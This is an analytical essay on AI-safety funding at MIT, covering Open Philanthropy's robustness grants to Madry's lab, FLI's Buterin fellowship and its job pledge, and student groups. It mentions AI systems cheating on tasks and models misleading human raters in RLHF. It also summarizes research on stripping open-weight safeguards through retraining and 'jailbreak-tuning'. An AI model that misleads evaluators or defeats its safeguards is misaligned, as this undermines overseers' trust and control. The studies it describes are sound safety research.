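The charge of irrelevance looks weaker now as a general claim. Whether algorithms can improve quickly without more compute is one of the main uncertainties about an intelligence explosion, and FutureTech has produced some of the few direct experiments on it. Still, defun had a point about the group's work as a whole, since a donor who cared only about extinction would probably have funded a narrower programme. The publications on MIT FutureTech's website include a test for AI systems that cheat on their tasks, which is clearly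 about safety, but also studies of quantum computing, energy prices and wages, and Wikipedia's influence on judges. Some of these predate the grants or had other funders.

Nobody in the discussion could really defend or attack the price with numbers. A university group with students, events and policy work costs more than a few papers, and Open Philanthropy may have been paying partly for respectability in Washington. Slattery noted that the 2024 Economic Report of the President cited the group's work. But Epoch also reaches policymakers, and on defun's figures it had received a little over half as much. Open Philanthropy has published no assessment of what its first three grants achieved, and it gave the group another $3.6 million the following year.

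## Aleksander Madry's adversarial robustness grant

Open Philanthropy paid the laboratory of Aleksander Madry (also spelled Mądry) to make AI systems more reliable, whereas it paid FutureTech to study AI from the outside. In February 2021 it recommended $1.43 million over three years for Madry's research on adversarial robustness, which it described "as a means to improve AI safety". The sum is exactly $1.3 million plus 10%, so it probably covered $1.3 million of research and $130,000 of overhead. The research money would pay for about four graduate students at $100,000 a year each.

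### One of a dozen awards

At least eleven other researchers received grants for the same purpose, most of them described in nearly the same words. Good Ventures' *University of Southern California — Adversarial Robustness Research* differs only in adding a second topic, how models perform on data unlike their training data. These amounts come from funders' pages and Longterm Wiki's *Grant*, an entry in a public database. A dash marks a missing date.

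| Researcher | University | Amount | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aleksander Madry | MIT | $1,430,000 | February 2021 | Open Philanthropy |
| Ludwig Schmidt | Washington | $730,000 | — | Open Philanthropy |
| Wieland Brendel | Tübingen | $590,000 | — | Open Philanthropy |
| Dimitris Tsipras | Stanford | $330,792 | — | Open Philanthropy |
| Shibani Santurkar | Stanford | $330,792 | August 2021 | Longterm Wiki |
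| Zico Kolter | Carnegie Mellon | $330,000 | — | Open Philanthropy |
| Dawn Song | UC Berkeley | $330,000 | — | Open Philanthropy |
| David Wagner | UC Berkeley | $330,000 | — | Open Philanthropy |
| Robin Jia | Southern California | $320,000 | August 2021 | Good Ventures |
| Matthias Hein | Tübingen | $300,000 | — | Open Philanthropy |
| Cihang Xie | UC Santa Cruz | $265,000 | January 2021 | Open Philanthropy |
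| Aditi Raghunathan | UC Berkeley | $87,829 | August 2021 | Open Philanthropy |

The twelve awards total about $5.4 million, of which Madry's is 27%. At least five were for early-career researchers, so Open Philanthropy was supporting careers as well as paying for results. The money was also concentrated in one academic circle, with just over half going to Madry, Schmidt, Tsipras and Santurkar. Schmidt and Tsipras had co-written the laboratory's best-known robustness paper with Madry, and Santurkar had been one of his doctoral students.

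Other funders were already paying for robustness research. *Feizi Funded by NIST to Develop Standard Evaluations of ML Robustness* (UMIACS, 2020) reports that in November 2020 the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government agency, was giving a University of Maryland researcher $387,000 over two years to develop measures of robustness. That is more per year than most of the researchers in the table received. Robustness was therefore less neglected than most of what Open Philanthropy funds, so the case for the grants depends more on whether they changed what good researchers worked on.

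### Adversarial examples and robust training

An adversarial example is an input that looks almost identical to an ordinary one but makes a model give the wrong answer. Changing the pixels of a photograph too slightly for a person to notice can make a classifier mislabel it, even if the classifier labeled the original correctly. This can happen even to models that are very accurate on ordinary images.

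The laboratory's main contribution came in 2017, more than three years before the award. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the defender's problem as

min over θ of E₍x,y₎ [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is an input, y is its correct label and θ are the model's parameters. L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse, and E is the average over the data. The set S contains every change δ that the attacker may make, for example any change that moves each pixel by at most a small amount ε.

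In the inner part of the formula, the attacker finds the allowed change that does the most damage to this model on this input. In the outer part, the developer chooses parameters that keep the average damage low. Ordinary training has only the outer part, with δ set to 0.

A linear classifier with two inputs is simple enough to solve by hand. It computes a score

s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

and answers +1 if the score is positive and −1 if it is negative. To do the most harm, an attacker who can move each input by up to ε pushes each one in whichever direction hurts the correct answer. The score then moves toward the wrong answer by

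ε × (|w₁| + |w₂|).

Suppose the correct label for an input of (1, 0.1) is +1, and an attacker can change each coordinate by up to ε = 0.2. Classifier A has weights (1, 10) and gives a score of 1 + 1 = 2, which is correct. Changing the input to (0.8, −0.1) lowers the score by 0.2 × 11 = 2.2, to −0.2, which is wrong. Classifier B has weights (1, 0), so the attacker can lower its score only from 1 to 0.8, and its answer stays correct.

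With a standard loss, ln(1 + e^(−ys)), the two classifiers compare as follows.

| Classifier | Loss on the original input | Loss on the worst allowed input |
|---|---|---|
| A, weights (1, 10) | 0.13 | 0.80 |
| B, weights (1, 0) | 0.31 | 0.37 |

Ordinary training would choose A, while robust training would choose B, which ignores the second input. That input is useful evidence, but its value is only 0.1 and the attacker can move it by 0.2, so the attacker can always reverse its sign. Ignoring it gives B a higher loss than A on unaltered inputs.

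The same arithmetic may explain why invisible changes to an image can badly mislead a classifier. A small color image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs. If a linear classifier gave each input a weight of 1 or −1, changing every input by 0.01 could shift the score by about 31.

### What the laboratory had shown

Nobody can solve the inner problem by hand for a neural network, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it with a standard search that repeatedly adjusts the input to increase the loss while staying inside S. They then trained the network on the altered inputs instead of the originals. A search of this kind may stop at a weak attack and miss a much stronger one, so they tested for that by restarting it from up to 100,000 random points around the same image. The searches ended at many different altered images, but the losses were all very similar.

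From this they conjectured that a network trained against their search would also resist any other attack that relies on the same kind of information about the network. They had good evidence but no proof, and they acknowledged that isolated, much worse inputs might exist. Some later descriptions omit this caveat. *Improving Deep Learning Model Robustness Against Adversarial Attack* (2022) describes the method as allowing models "robust to any class of attacks", which is more than the experiments showed.

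On handwritten digits, Mądry and colleagues' best network stayed more than 89% accurate against the strongest attacks they tried. On CIFAR10, a set of small color photographs, accuracy was only 46%. The figures rose to 95% and 64% against weaker attackers who could not inspect the network. Robust networks also had to be considerably larger than networks that only needed to classify ordinary images. Mądry and colleagues concluded that secure neural networks were "within reach", published their code and invited other researchers to break the models. The results on digits supported that optimism much better than the results on photographs, where the network misclassified more than half of the attacked images even though it had only ten categories to choose from.

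By 2021, Open Philanthropy was paying an established laboratory to continue a line of work that the lab had helped define. The funder's entry lists no resulting papers, so the only way to link papers to the award is through the acknowledgements in the lab's work from 2021 onward. Two years into the award, Madry still described robustness and readiness for real-world use as the aims of his research.

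### Would robust image classifiers make advanced AI safer?

The entry for Madry's award gives no reason beyond the phrase about AI safety. Daniel Dewey, one of the award's two investigators, also handled a related $100,000 gift to Stanford for research on machine-learning security, for which Open Philanthropy explained its reasoning more clearly. It wrote that such research examines models' worst-case performance and is a promising way to ensure that they are "doing the right thing" in general. It also expected more funding to move the field in a direction it favored, and called the gift "a small nudge". It again gave progress in worst-case robustness as the reason when it reimbursed four researchers $2,351 for computing costs.

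The argument seems sound, though limited. Developers usually test a model on a sample of ordinary inputs and report its average performance. If a single failure could be disastrous, the average is the wrong measure, because a failure that occurs once in ten million cases will probably never appear in the sample. Someone has to search for it deliberately. Image classifiers were an easy place to learn how to do that, since researchers could define the attack exactly and score the defense with one number.

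But much of this precision came from the choice of S. For images, "no pixel changes by more than ε" is a rough but usable definition of a change that should not matter, though Mądry and colleagues wanted better definitions of similarity. Language models have no obvious equivalent. Changing one word can reverse the meaning of a request, and two requests with no words in common can mean the same thing. A person who wants dangerous help also has no reason to stay close to an innocent request.

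Robustness also doesn't show whether a model has the right aims. A model could resist every manipulated input and still reliably do something its developers did not intend. The formula takes the correct label y as given, but a large part of the alignment problem for advanced AI is that people may not know the right answer, or may not be able to tell whether the model has given it.

Adversarial robustness also connects directly to alignment. Developers often train a language model to score well with a second model that predicts what people will approve of. This training can find outputs that the second model rates far too highly, which are effectively adversarial examples. A more robust second model would help, but robustness is one possible fix among several. Developers can also keep collecting new human judgements during training and correct the errors as they appear.

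By 2026 the general concern with worst-case behavior had held up better than its original setting, image classification. OpenAI says its Astra model can, with the right tools and access, find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's September 2026 *Path to Astra* says this capability requires stronger safeguards, and it covers robustness against cyber abuse alongside alignment and monitoring. The developer still needs to know the worst that somebody can get the system to do, which is what the inner half of the formula represents. But the possible harm is far greater than a mislabeled photograph, and nobody can list the allowed inputs in advance.

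Open Philanthropy's own grants moved in this direction, though some later ones stayed with the original subject, including $575,000 that it recommended for Matthias Bethge at Tübingen. A $45,000 grant went through BERI to a project led by Stephen Casper, a doctoral student in Dylan Hadfield-Menell's group at MIT, which Open Philanthropy describes as work on latent adversarial training for large language models. During this training, researchers make small changes to the numbers inside the model instead of to the text it reads. That partly avoids the problem of defining a small change to a sentence, and the min-max formula carries over almost unchanged. Researchers still have to show that resisting these internal changes makes a model resist the requests that people actually write.

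The grant's premise was partly right. The habit of searching for the worst case carried over to language models, as did the basic form of the training problem. The guarantee that made the 2017 work so attractive did not carry over, because it depended on a small, well-defined set of attacks.

### Madry's move to OpenAI

Madry went to OpenAI before the three years were up. In March 2023, a biography for a US House hearing, *Dr. Aleksander Mądry, MIT* (2023), listed only MIT among his current posts. By 6 December he was addressing a Senate forum as OpenAI's head of preparedness. *Statement of Aleksander Mądry, Head of Preparedness, OpenAI* (2023) described an approach to safety with a specific focus on catastrophic risk. In *Preparedness @ OpenAl* (2023), a talk published three days later, he said the preparedness team was new and that he was still building it.

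He held the post for less than a year after that. In July 2024 OpenAI moved him to research on AI reasoning. According to Reuters (2024), chief executive Sam Altman said Madry was working on a very important research project, and a spokesperson described a bigger role in the research organization. But a person who saw the internal announcement told The Information that the new job did not seem nearly as prominent. OpenAI said he would still work on safety, according to a CNBC report carried by NBC Connecticut.

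Madry resigned in May 2026. In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the preparedness team in July, but the company says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). On 23 October La Nación's *Prioridad central* (2026) reported that Madry was returning to OpenAI to work with Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist.

Madry's 2023 move took him from studying image classifiers to judging whether some of the most capable models in the world were too dangerous to release. A donor worried about catastrophic risk might well regard that as a success. Another researcher in the programme, Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon, leads OpenAI's safety panel (O'Brien, 2025, *The professor leading OpenAI’s safety panel*). The awards show that Open Philanthropy was good at picking people who would later matter to AI safety. They are much weaker evidence that its money put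 those people in their roles, because both were senior academics whom OpenAI might easily have recruited without the grants.

### What remained at MIT

If the award ran on schedule, it ended around February 2024, when Madry was working for OpenAI. That July he was still director of MIT's Center for Deployable Machine Learning and a co-lead of its AI Policy Forum, but was on leave from both. A professor on leave can continue to supervise students, so the laboratory may have spent the money roughly as planned. Starting new projects or recruiting new students is much harder while on leave.

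Open Philanthropy does not appear to have renewed the grant. In November 2025 its list of awards to MIT still contained only one for robustness. It did fund some of the other robustness researchers again. Xie received $114,000 for two graduate students in January 2023, according to Good Ventures' *University of California Santa Cruz — Adversarial Robustness Research (2023)*. Raghunathan, by then a professor at Carnegie Mellon, received $343,235 over three years from Open Philanthropy for research on adversarial examples. Madry's absence is the most likely reason MIT received nothing similar, though neither side has given a reason.

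The laboratory was probably much more vulnerable to losing Madry than to running short of money. He already held an endowed chair and had won a National Science Foundation award for early-career researchers, and the 2017 paper came before Open Philanthropy's grant. That three-year grant could not prevent a company from hiring him.

The laboratory's doctoral students were leaving anyway, as is normal. Tsipras and Santurkar had gone to Stanford and Schmidt to the University of Washington. All three stayed in the field, and Open Philanthropy supported each of them directly at their new universities. Some work on robustness continued at MIT in Casper's project, which focused on language models under a different professor, with a grant about 3% the size of Madry's.

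## The Future of Life Institute's PhD fellowship at MIT

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) runs fellowships that support individual researchers, whereas Open Philanthropy paid Madry's award to his university for research on a specific topic. The main beneficiary at MIT has been Stephen Casper, a doctoral student. Vitalik Buterin's 2021 gift to FLI funded the fellowships.

### What a fellow receives

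The Vitalik Buterin PhD Fellowship in AI Existential Safety is open to new students who plan to work on that subject and to existing students who would otherwise have no funding for it. According to the Future of Life Institute (FLI)'s *Technical PhD Fellowships*, fellows receive tuition and fees for five years, a stipend of $40,000 a year at American, British and Canadian universities, and a $10,000 fund for expenses such as travel and computing. FLI can extend the funding beyond five years. It also refunds shortlisted applicants' application fees for up to five PhD programmes.

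The value of one fellowship is

5 × (annual tuition + annual stipend) + research fund.

MIT charged about $64,000 in tuition for 2025–26. At that price, the fellowship is worth 5 × ($64,000 + $40,000) + $10,000, or $530,000, about 60% of which goes to MIT as tuition. If FLI pays the research fund every year, as its 2022 description seemed to imply, the total is $570,000. Tuition increases of 3% or 4% a year would add about $20,000.

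FLI defines AI existential safety research quite narrowly. The definition covers analysis of the most probable ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe, and of which research would make one less likely. It also covers technical work that could, if it succeeded, help reduce the existential risk from highly capable AI to extremely low levels. FLI's examples include checking whether a model will behave safely in situations unlike its training, and designing systems whose objectives give them no reason to deceive their overseers or amass resources.

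Research on preventing self-driving car crashes or discrimination by software that predicts reoffending does not automatically qualify for the fellowship. FLI calls this work valuable but outside the fellowship's scope. It also excludes research that simply makes AI more competent. A student can still work on any of these as part of a coherent plan to reduce existential risk, which leaves a lot to the reviewers' judgement.

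### The MIT fellows

FLI lists 17 technical PhD fellows. Six are at the University of California, Berkeley, and only Casper, in the class of 2022, is at MIT. Jones (2022) reported in *FLI July 2022 Newsletter* that a panel of 25 outside academics had chosen that class of eight PhD students and one postdoctoral researcher from almost 100 applicants. Later classes had only two or three PhD students a year.

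A second MIT researcher, Peter S. Park, is in the 2023 class of the Future of Life Institute's *Technical Postdoctoral Fellowships*, which pay a stipend of $80,000 a year and the same research fund. Park held his fellowship in the Tegmark Lab at MIT while also directing a nonprofit, Stake Out AI, according to The Conversation's *Peter S. Park*. Max Tegmark, who runs the lab, co-founded FLI, so the institute was paying for a researcher in its co-founder's group, which is an obvious potential conflict of interest. FLI's board has a policy on such conflicts, but no account has come to light of how FLI chose the 2023 class or whether Tegmark took part.

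FLI also funds doctoral students through its *US-China AI Governance PhD Fellowships*, but none of the five fellows is at MIT.

### Casper and the Algorithmic Alignment Group

Casper joined Dylan Hadfield-Menell's Algorithmic Alignment Group. Hadfield-Menell writes in *Dylan Hadfield-Menell* that the group interprets and evaluates the internals of AI systems, studies how they can learn reliably from human feedback, and designs institutions to oversee them. Casper was interested in finding and fixing flaws in how neural networks handle concepts that people understand. The Future of Life Institute's *Stephen Casper* describes him as an effective altruist, so the fellowship had a personal link to the movement, although FLI is separate from it.

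Casper became central to the group's output. He is an author of 20 of the 31 papers that the Algorithmic Alignment Group lists from 2022 to 2025. Some of the 2022 papers probably predate the fellowship, but he is also an author of 16 of the 24 papers from 2023 onward. The list includes work that FLI's definition would not obviously cover, such as papers on deepfake videos and on how well image generators imitate human artists. FLI seems to have given him a good deal of freedom once it chose him.

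The best-known of these papers is *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), by Casper, Davies and colleagues. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people choose between pairs of answers, and a reward model learns from these choices to predict people's approval. An AI assistant then learns to give answers that the reward model scores highly.

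Casper and 31 co-authors reviewed the research on what goes wrong at each step. They separated problems that developers might fix within RLHF from problems they considered fundamental, which would need a different method or safeguards outside the training process. At the feedback step, people cannot reliably judge answers to very difficult questions, and a model can earn approval by misleading them. At the next step, a reward model can learn to reward the wrong things even from correct judgements. Even an assistant that received correct rewards throughout training can behave badly in new situations.

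Another of the fundamental problems is that a single reward model cannot represent people who disagree. A common formula for the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

where r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers. Suppose 60% of people prefer A. The difference in scores that fits this is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Developers usually add a penalty, with a strength β, for moving too far from the original model. The best policy under that penalty changes the odds of giving A as follows:

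new odds = old odds × e^((r_A − r_B)/β)

If the original model gave each answer half the time and β is 0.1, the new odds are about 58 to 1, so the assistant will give the majority's answer 98% of the time, although 40% of people wanted the other one. A smaller β would bring that figure closer to 100%.

The paper reviews existing work and reports no new experiments. The researchers used their judgement to label problems "fundamental" and did not prove that they were. Some of these problems also affect any other method that relies on people to recognize good behavior. Casper and colleagues wanted developers to combine RLHF with other safeguards rather than abandon it, and to disclose enough about their training for outsiders to check it.

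FLI counts the paper as a joint result of three of its fellows, because Xin Cynthia Chen in Zurich and Usman Anwar in Cambridge were also authors. All three were in the first class. Their collaboration is some evidence that the fellowship built a research network as well as paying stipends, though people in a field this small often work together anyway.

### Safeguards for open-weight models

Casper's later research moved toward open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters, or weights, for anyone to download. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can filter requests and close the accounts of people who misuse it. Users of an open-weight model can remove the filters, retrain the model on whatever they like and pass on the result, and the developer cannot recall it.

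In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2025), Casper, O'Brien and colleagues set out 16 unsolved problems, from choosing training data to tracking modified models after release. They argue that more research is needed because most safety techniques were designed for models that stay under the developer's control.

In experiments from the same year, Che, Casper and colleagues tested methods for making a model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge and found that 16 steps of retraining, which take very little computing power, could undo the best of them. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues had more success in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by removing text about dangerous biology from the training data before training a 6.9-billion-parameter model. The model then resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on such text, with no visible loss of other abilities. But it could still use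 dangerous information supplied in the prompt, for instance through a search tool, so filtering the data protects against only some kinds of misuse.

By February 2026 Casper and his co-authors were trying to standardize these tests. Their TamperBench, which the research nonprofit FAR.AI summarizes in *Stephen Casper*, compares 21 open-weight models under nine types of attack and measures whether the models stay useful. The most severe attack was generally "jailbreak-tuning", which retrains a model to comply with requests written to get around its safeguards. Without a common test, a developer can make a safeguard look strong by trying only weak attacks. Madry's laboratory had faced the same difficulty with images.

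### From MIT to Harvard

Casper also did a research residency at the British government's AI Security Institute and wrote for the International AI Safety Report. FLI was still supporting him in April 2025, according to SCAI's *Stephen Casper* (2025). He has since completed his PhD and become an assistant professor of public policy at Harvard, according to Harvard Kennedy School's *Stephen Casper*. If the fellowship ran from autumn 2022 to mid-2026, it cost FLI a little over $400,000.

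For that price FLI helped to train a professor who can teach and supervise others, which is close to what the programme was meant to do. It is much harder to say whether he would have become one without the fellowship. Hadfield-Menell had other money for students, and someone with Casper's record would probably have found a place at MIT. The fellowship more likely gave Casper independence, since he didn't need to fit his research to a grant his supervisor had won for something else.

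In a 2026 interview with Liron Shapira, host of the podcast *Doom Debates*, Casper said he would like to halt research on aligning superintelligent systems with their creators' goals, which is a large part of what AI alignment usually means. Many funders of alignment research would not like this change in his opinions. The institute's money did not commit him to its original research agenda or to anyone else's.

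### Other money for the group

Hadfield-Menell's largest identifiable supporter outside effective altruism is Schmidt Sciences, the philanthropic organisation of Wendy Schmidt and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. He became an early-career fellow in its AI2050 programme in 2022, according to Schmidt Sciences' *Dylan Hadfield-Menell*. The money paid for graduate students and computing, and he credits it with letting him pursue unconventional ideas.

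Schmidt Sciences' *Humility by Design* describes one result, a method called GOOD (Goals from Open-Ended Dialogue). An AI assistant lists several things the user might want, ranks them by probability and asks questions until it is confident enough to act. The group had found that even well-tuned assistants often acted too early on shaky guesses, and that people changed their goals during the conversation. GOOD addresses one weakness of RLHF, which teaches an assistant what people in general prefer but not what a particular user wants at the moment. The funder's account gives no figures for how much the questions helped.

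Open Philanthropy's identifiable support for the group is small, apart from Hadfield-Menell's undisclosed share of the 2022 alignment awards. Good Ventures' *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* (2024) dates the $30,000 grant for the group to September 2024. Spread over three years, that is $10,000 a year, about a tenth of what FLI was paying for one student. The separate $45,000 was for Casper's project on latent adversarial training, a method on which the group published two papers in 2024.

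### The pledge

FLI now requires new Buterin fellows to confirm that they know its assessment of jobs at companies that are racing to build human-level or superhuman AI and are not pushing for strong binding regulation. FLI considers taking such a job, even on a safety team, "a net negative for humanity", and it names Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI as examples of these companies. By contrast, a donor worried about catastrophic risk could have seen Madry's move to OpenAI as a success.

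A fellow who joins such a company within two years of completing the fellowship agrees to "donate half of my gross compensation each month," including bonuses and stock options, to a charity acceptable to both the fellow and FLI. The postdoctoral fellowship has the same condition, but FLI does not list it among the terms of its governance fellowship.

Suppose a former fellow earns $600,000 a year at one of these companies, $400,000 in cash and $200,000 in shares. At a flat 40% tax rate, she would keep $360,000 without the pledge. With the pledge, she gives away $300,000, and how much she keeps depends heavily on how the gift is taxed.

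| | No pledge | Pledge, gift fully deductible | Pledge, gift not deductible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gross pay | $600,000 | $600,000 | $600,000 |
| Donation | $0 | $300,000 | $300,000 |
| Tax at 40% | $240,000 | $120,000 | $240,000 |
| Left over | $360,000 | $180,000 | $60,000 |

American law limits deductions for charitable gifts, so a fellow in the United States would probably end up somewhat below $180,000. A fellow in a country without such deductions could end up close to the figure in the last column.

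The wording doesn't make clear how long the obligation lasts. If she joins 18 months after her fellowship ends, she might have to donate half her pay only for the six months left in the two-year period, which would be $150,000, or for as long as she stays, which would be $1.5 million over five years. The second reading fits the text slightly better because the text gives no end date for the donations.

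Shares raise a further difficulty because a company may promise them to an employee long before she owns any. A researcher named Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after four months, told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that employees there must stay six months before their equity vests, or becomes theirs. A fellow in the same position would owe nothing on the shares if FLI counts them when they vest, but would owe half their value if FLI counts them when the company grants them, even though she never owned them.

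FLI also does not explain who decides whether a company is still racing or has started to push for regulation, how a named company could get off the list, or what happens if the fellow and FLI cannot agree on a charity. A student who leaves a fellowship early to take a job may not have "completed" it. FLI could settle most of these questions by publishing short definitions.

The date FLI introduced the pledge is not public. FLI mentioned nothing like it when it announced the fellowship in 2021 or described the terms for the first class in 2022. The pledge appears on the pages for the round with deadlines in November 2025 and January 2026, so it most likely applied to the class of 2026 and possibly to earlier ones. There is no sign that Casper ever signed it. It would not restrict him at Harvard, and his university profile says that he never has worked and never will work for big tech.

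FLI says it wants a research community without financial conflicts of interest, and its concern about them is reasonable. A safety researcher who owns shares in an AI company gets richer when investors think well of the company, and so may hesitate to publish something alarming. Coxon made the same point when he left, saying he no longer had anything to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". A student who hopes for a job at one of these companies may also become cautious years before applying. FLI could also fairly complain if it paid half a million dollars to train someone and a very rich company then hired them. The pledge still allows someone who sincerely believes that a company's safety team is the best place to work to go there on half pay.

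But these companies may be the best place to work. They have the most capable models and the computing power to study them, and they decide what to release. If careful people stay away, the companies will still fill the jobs, perhaps with people who care less about safety. The pledge also treats five different companies alike. It probably discourages some strong applicants from taking the fellowship, and it is hardest on those without savings or family money. It also doesn't remove the conflict of interest, since a fellow who gives away half her shares still profits from the other half.

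The pledge seems better suited to keeping FLI from subsidizing the companies than to making their safety researchers independent. FLI cannot yet know whether the pledge works, because a student who began a five-year fellowship in 2026 would finish in 2031, and the two-year period would end in 2033.

### Buterin's gift and his break with FLI

Buterin gave FLI far more than he intended. In 2021 the creators of Shiba Inu, a joke cryptocurrency, sent him half of the coin's supply to promote it, and his holding was soon worth more than $1 billion on paper. Buterin expected the price to collapse. He exchanged some of the coins and gave the proceeds to various causes, then divided the rest equally between an Indian medical relief fund and FLI, according to CryptoPotato's *Vitalik Buterin Distances Himself From FLI’s Push on AI Safety*. So few people were trading the coin that he thought FLI could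 sell its share for perhaps $10 million to $25 million, but it raised about $500 million.

FLI describes the donation as unconditional and uses part of it as an endowment. In 2024 it spent $17 million, about half of it on grants to other organisations, and raised only $85,000 from individuals and new donors, according to FLI's *Finances*. The endowment covered the difference. Even a fifth of the original $500 million would fund nearly six years of spending at that rate. Buterin has no formal or informal role in FLI's decisions, so the institute did not need his approval to keep operating.

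On 13 March 2026 Buterin wrote on X that he had supported FLI in 2021 because of its plan, which covered biological, nuclear and AI risks and included work to promote peace and help people find out what is true. He said FLI had since turned to cultural and political action on AI. He feared that large, well-funded political campaigns could provoke a backlash, or produce solutions that were "both authoritarian and fragile" even if nobody intended that.

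Buterin's main example was biosecurity. Bitcoinist's *Vitalik Buterin’s SHIB Gift Backfires?* quotes his objection to built-in guards that make AI models, and machines that produce biological material, refuse dangerous requests. People can get around such guards by rewording a request or retraining the model. He argued that governments that depend on these guards may end up banning open-source AI and then backing one supposedly good company to dominate everyone else. He preferred technology that helps people defend themselves, and had recently committed about $40 million to secure hardware and systems.

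Casper's research partly supports Buterin's technical point. If 16 steps of retraining can remove a safeguard, a policy that relies on it is fragile. But filtering the training data gave much more durable protection, so some protections can survive the release of a model's weights, and a government that had them would have less reason to ban open models. The political part of Buterin's argument is more speculative. A weak safeguard could lead to a ban, but it could also lead to better safeguards or to screening elsewhere, such as at companies that sell synthetic DNA.

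FLI's side of the disagreement is known mainly through Buterin, as no separate public reply from the institute is known. He says FLI told him that circumstances had changed since 2021, because human-level AI was now much closer and the large AI companies had big lobbying budgets that somebody had to counter. This explanation is plausible on its face. The break was only partial, since Buterin ended his post by praising an FLI-supported declaration on keeping humans in charge of AI as a good way forward.

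### The pause in 2026

In autumn 2026, FLI is not accepting applications for any of its fellowships, including the PhD, postdoctoral and governance schemes. FLI explains in *Fellowships* that it is pausing to reflect on the programme and reassess its direction, and that it has no timeline for a decision. It has not announced any cut to existing fellows' support.

There is no evidence that this and Buterin's post were causally connected, though the fellowships carry his name and both events happened in the same year. FLI does not mention him in its explanation, and press accounts of his post do not mention the fellowships. He had already given the money and had no power to stop the programme.

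A shortage of funds is not a convincing explanation either. FLI had appointed 12 technical PhD fellows by 2024, and supporting all of them at MIT's prices would have cost about $1.4 million a year, or 8% of its 2024 spending. FLI might have decided that advocacy is now a better use of its money. That would fit Buterin's description of its new priorities, but FLI has not given it as a reason. It may also want to reconsider a five-year commitment because it expects AI to change so much in that time.

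The immediate loss to MIT is small. FLI has listed no new fellow there since Park in 2023, and Casper has already gone to Harvard. Students who want to join Hadfield-Menell's group now have one less way to bring their own funding and will depend more on the grants he wins.

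## Open Philanthropy's support for MIT students

Open Philanthropy chose its first class of doctoral fellows in 2018, four years before FLI did, and gave them much more freedom over what to study. It later began paying for MIT AI Alignment (MAIA), a student group that introduces people to AI risk and helps some become researchers. Critics have focused far more on groups like MAIA than on the fellowships, accusing the groups of steering undergraduates toward one view of AI.

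### The Open Phil AI Fellowship

The funding was similar to that of the Buterin fellowship. For the autumn 2021 round, *Open Phil AI Fellowship* (Bergal, 2021) advertised up to five years of tuition and fees, a stipend of $40,000 a year, and $10,000 for travel, equipment and other research costs. Students who already had funding could also apply.

Open Philanthropy wanted strong students who were interested in making the large, long-term effects of AI a central focus. It gave fellows "a broad mandate to think through which kinds of research" would be most valuable, according to *Open Phil AI Fellowship*, its entry for the 2019 class. It also hoped to create a community of researchers who trusted and argued with each other, and planned one or two gatherings a year.

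Four of the 41 fellows in the five known classes were at MIT.

| Class | Applicants | Fellows | Total | Fellows at MIT | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Over 180 | 7 | $1,135,000 | Jon Gauthier | Good Ventures |
| 2019 | Over 175 | 8 | $2,325,000 | Andrew Ilyas, Julius Adebayo | Open Philanthropy |
| 2020 | Over 380 | 10 | $2,300,000 | None | Open Philanthropy |
| 2021 | 397 | 5 | $1,300,000 | Tan Zhi-Xuan | Good Ventures |
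| 2022 | — | 11 | $1,840,000 | None | Open Philanthropy |

For 2021, Open Philanthropy reports a total of four fellows and $1.0 million but describes five people, so the Good Ventures figures are probably right. If each of the four MIT fellows cost the average for their class, together they cost about $1.0 million. The $27.7 million in direct awards to MIT excludes this money.

The four worked on different topics. Gauthier built computational models of how people learn and understand language, partly to find better objectives for AI systems that use language, according to Open Philanthropy. Ilyas wanted to make machine learning robust and reliable, which was also the focus of Madry's laboratory. Adebayo looked for ways to make systems provably meet requirements on privacy, bias and fairness. Adebayo's award is a small counterexample to the common criticism that donors like Open Philanthropy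 ignore those present-day problems.

Tan's research was the closest to AI alignment. Tan studied how a program could infer people's goals from their actions while allowing for the fact that people plan imperfectly. Suppose a woman cycles to work on 80% of days and drives on the rest, and this morning she picks up her car keys. A program that treats people as perfect planners would be certain that she means to drive. If the program allows for a 10% chance that she picks up the wrong keys, the probability that she means to cycle is

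(0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9) ≈ 0.31

which is high enough that the program should ask before it starts the car.

Open Philanthropy's entries describe the fellows only when they won the award, so they can't show whether the money changed what anyone worked on. A student who beat several hundred other applicants would probably have finished a PhD without it. No records of a class after 2022 have been found.

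### From a reading course to a job

MAIA grew out of a group of about 15 Harvard and MIT students who met weekly to read papers on AI alignment. In autumn 2022 they expanded it into two organisations, one at each university. More than 230 people applied for the joint introductory course and about 130 enrolled. About 60 were still attending when the organisers wrote *Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment* that December. They reported that many more students dropped out at MIT than at Harvard, and thought the reasons might include a later start, fewer groups of friends taking part together, and the lack of an office at MIT.

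MIT AI Alignment (MAIA) now has an office, and the introductory course has become its main programme. About ten students meet there with two facilitators over dinner each week for eight weeks, with no homework. According to MAIA's *Get Involved*, the course covers where AI is heading, evidence that models are misaligned, how misalignment could cause harm, technical remedies, policy and careers.

Anyone who has taken the course or has similar experience can apply for membership. Members get desk space at any hour, free computing, weekly research discussions and technical training with hired teaching assistants. MAIA also runs a bootcamp outside term for students who know Python and some linear algebra. By the end, students should be able to reproduce published machine-learning papers.

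MAIA's partner in the bootcamp is its parent organisation, the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative (CBAI). CBAI says four people, including organisers of the two student groups, founded it in late 2022 to increase the number of researchers working on AI risk. It runs a research fellowship that provides housing, an office in Harvard Square and up to $10,000 of computing per person. CBAI reported that about half of the first cohort received extensions. Some of that cohort later worked at the interpretability company Goodfire and the safety nonprofit Redwood Research, according to CBAI's *Workshops and Events Lead*.

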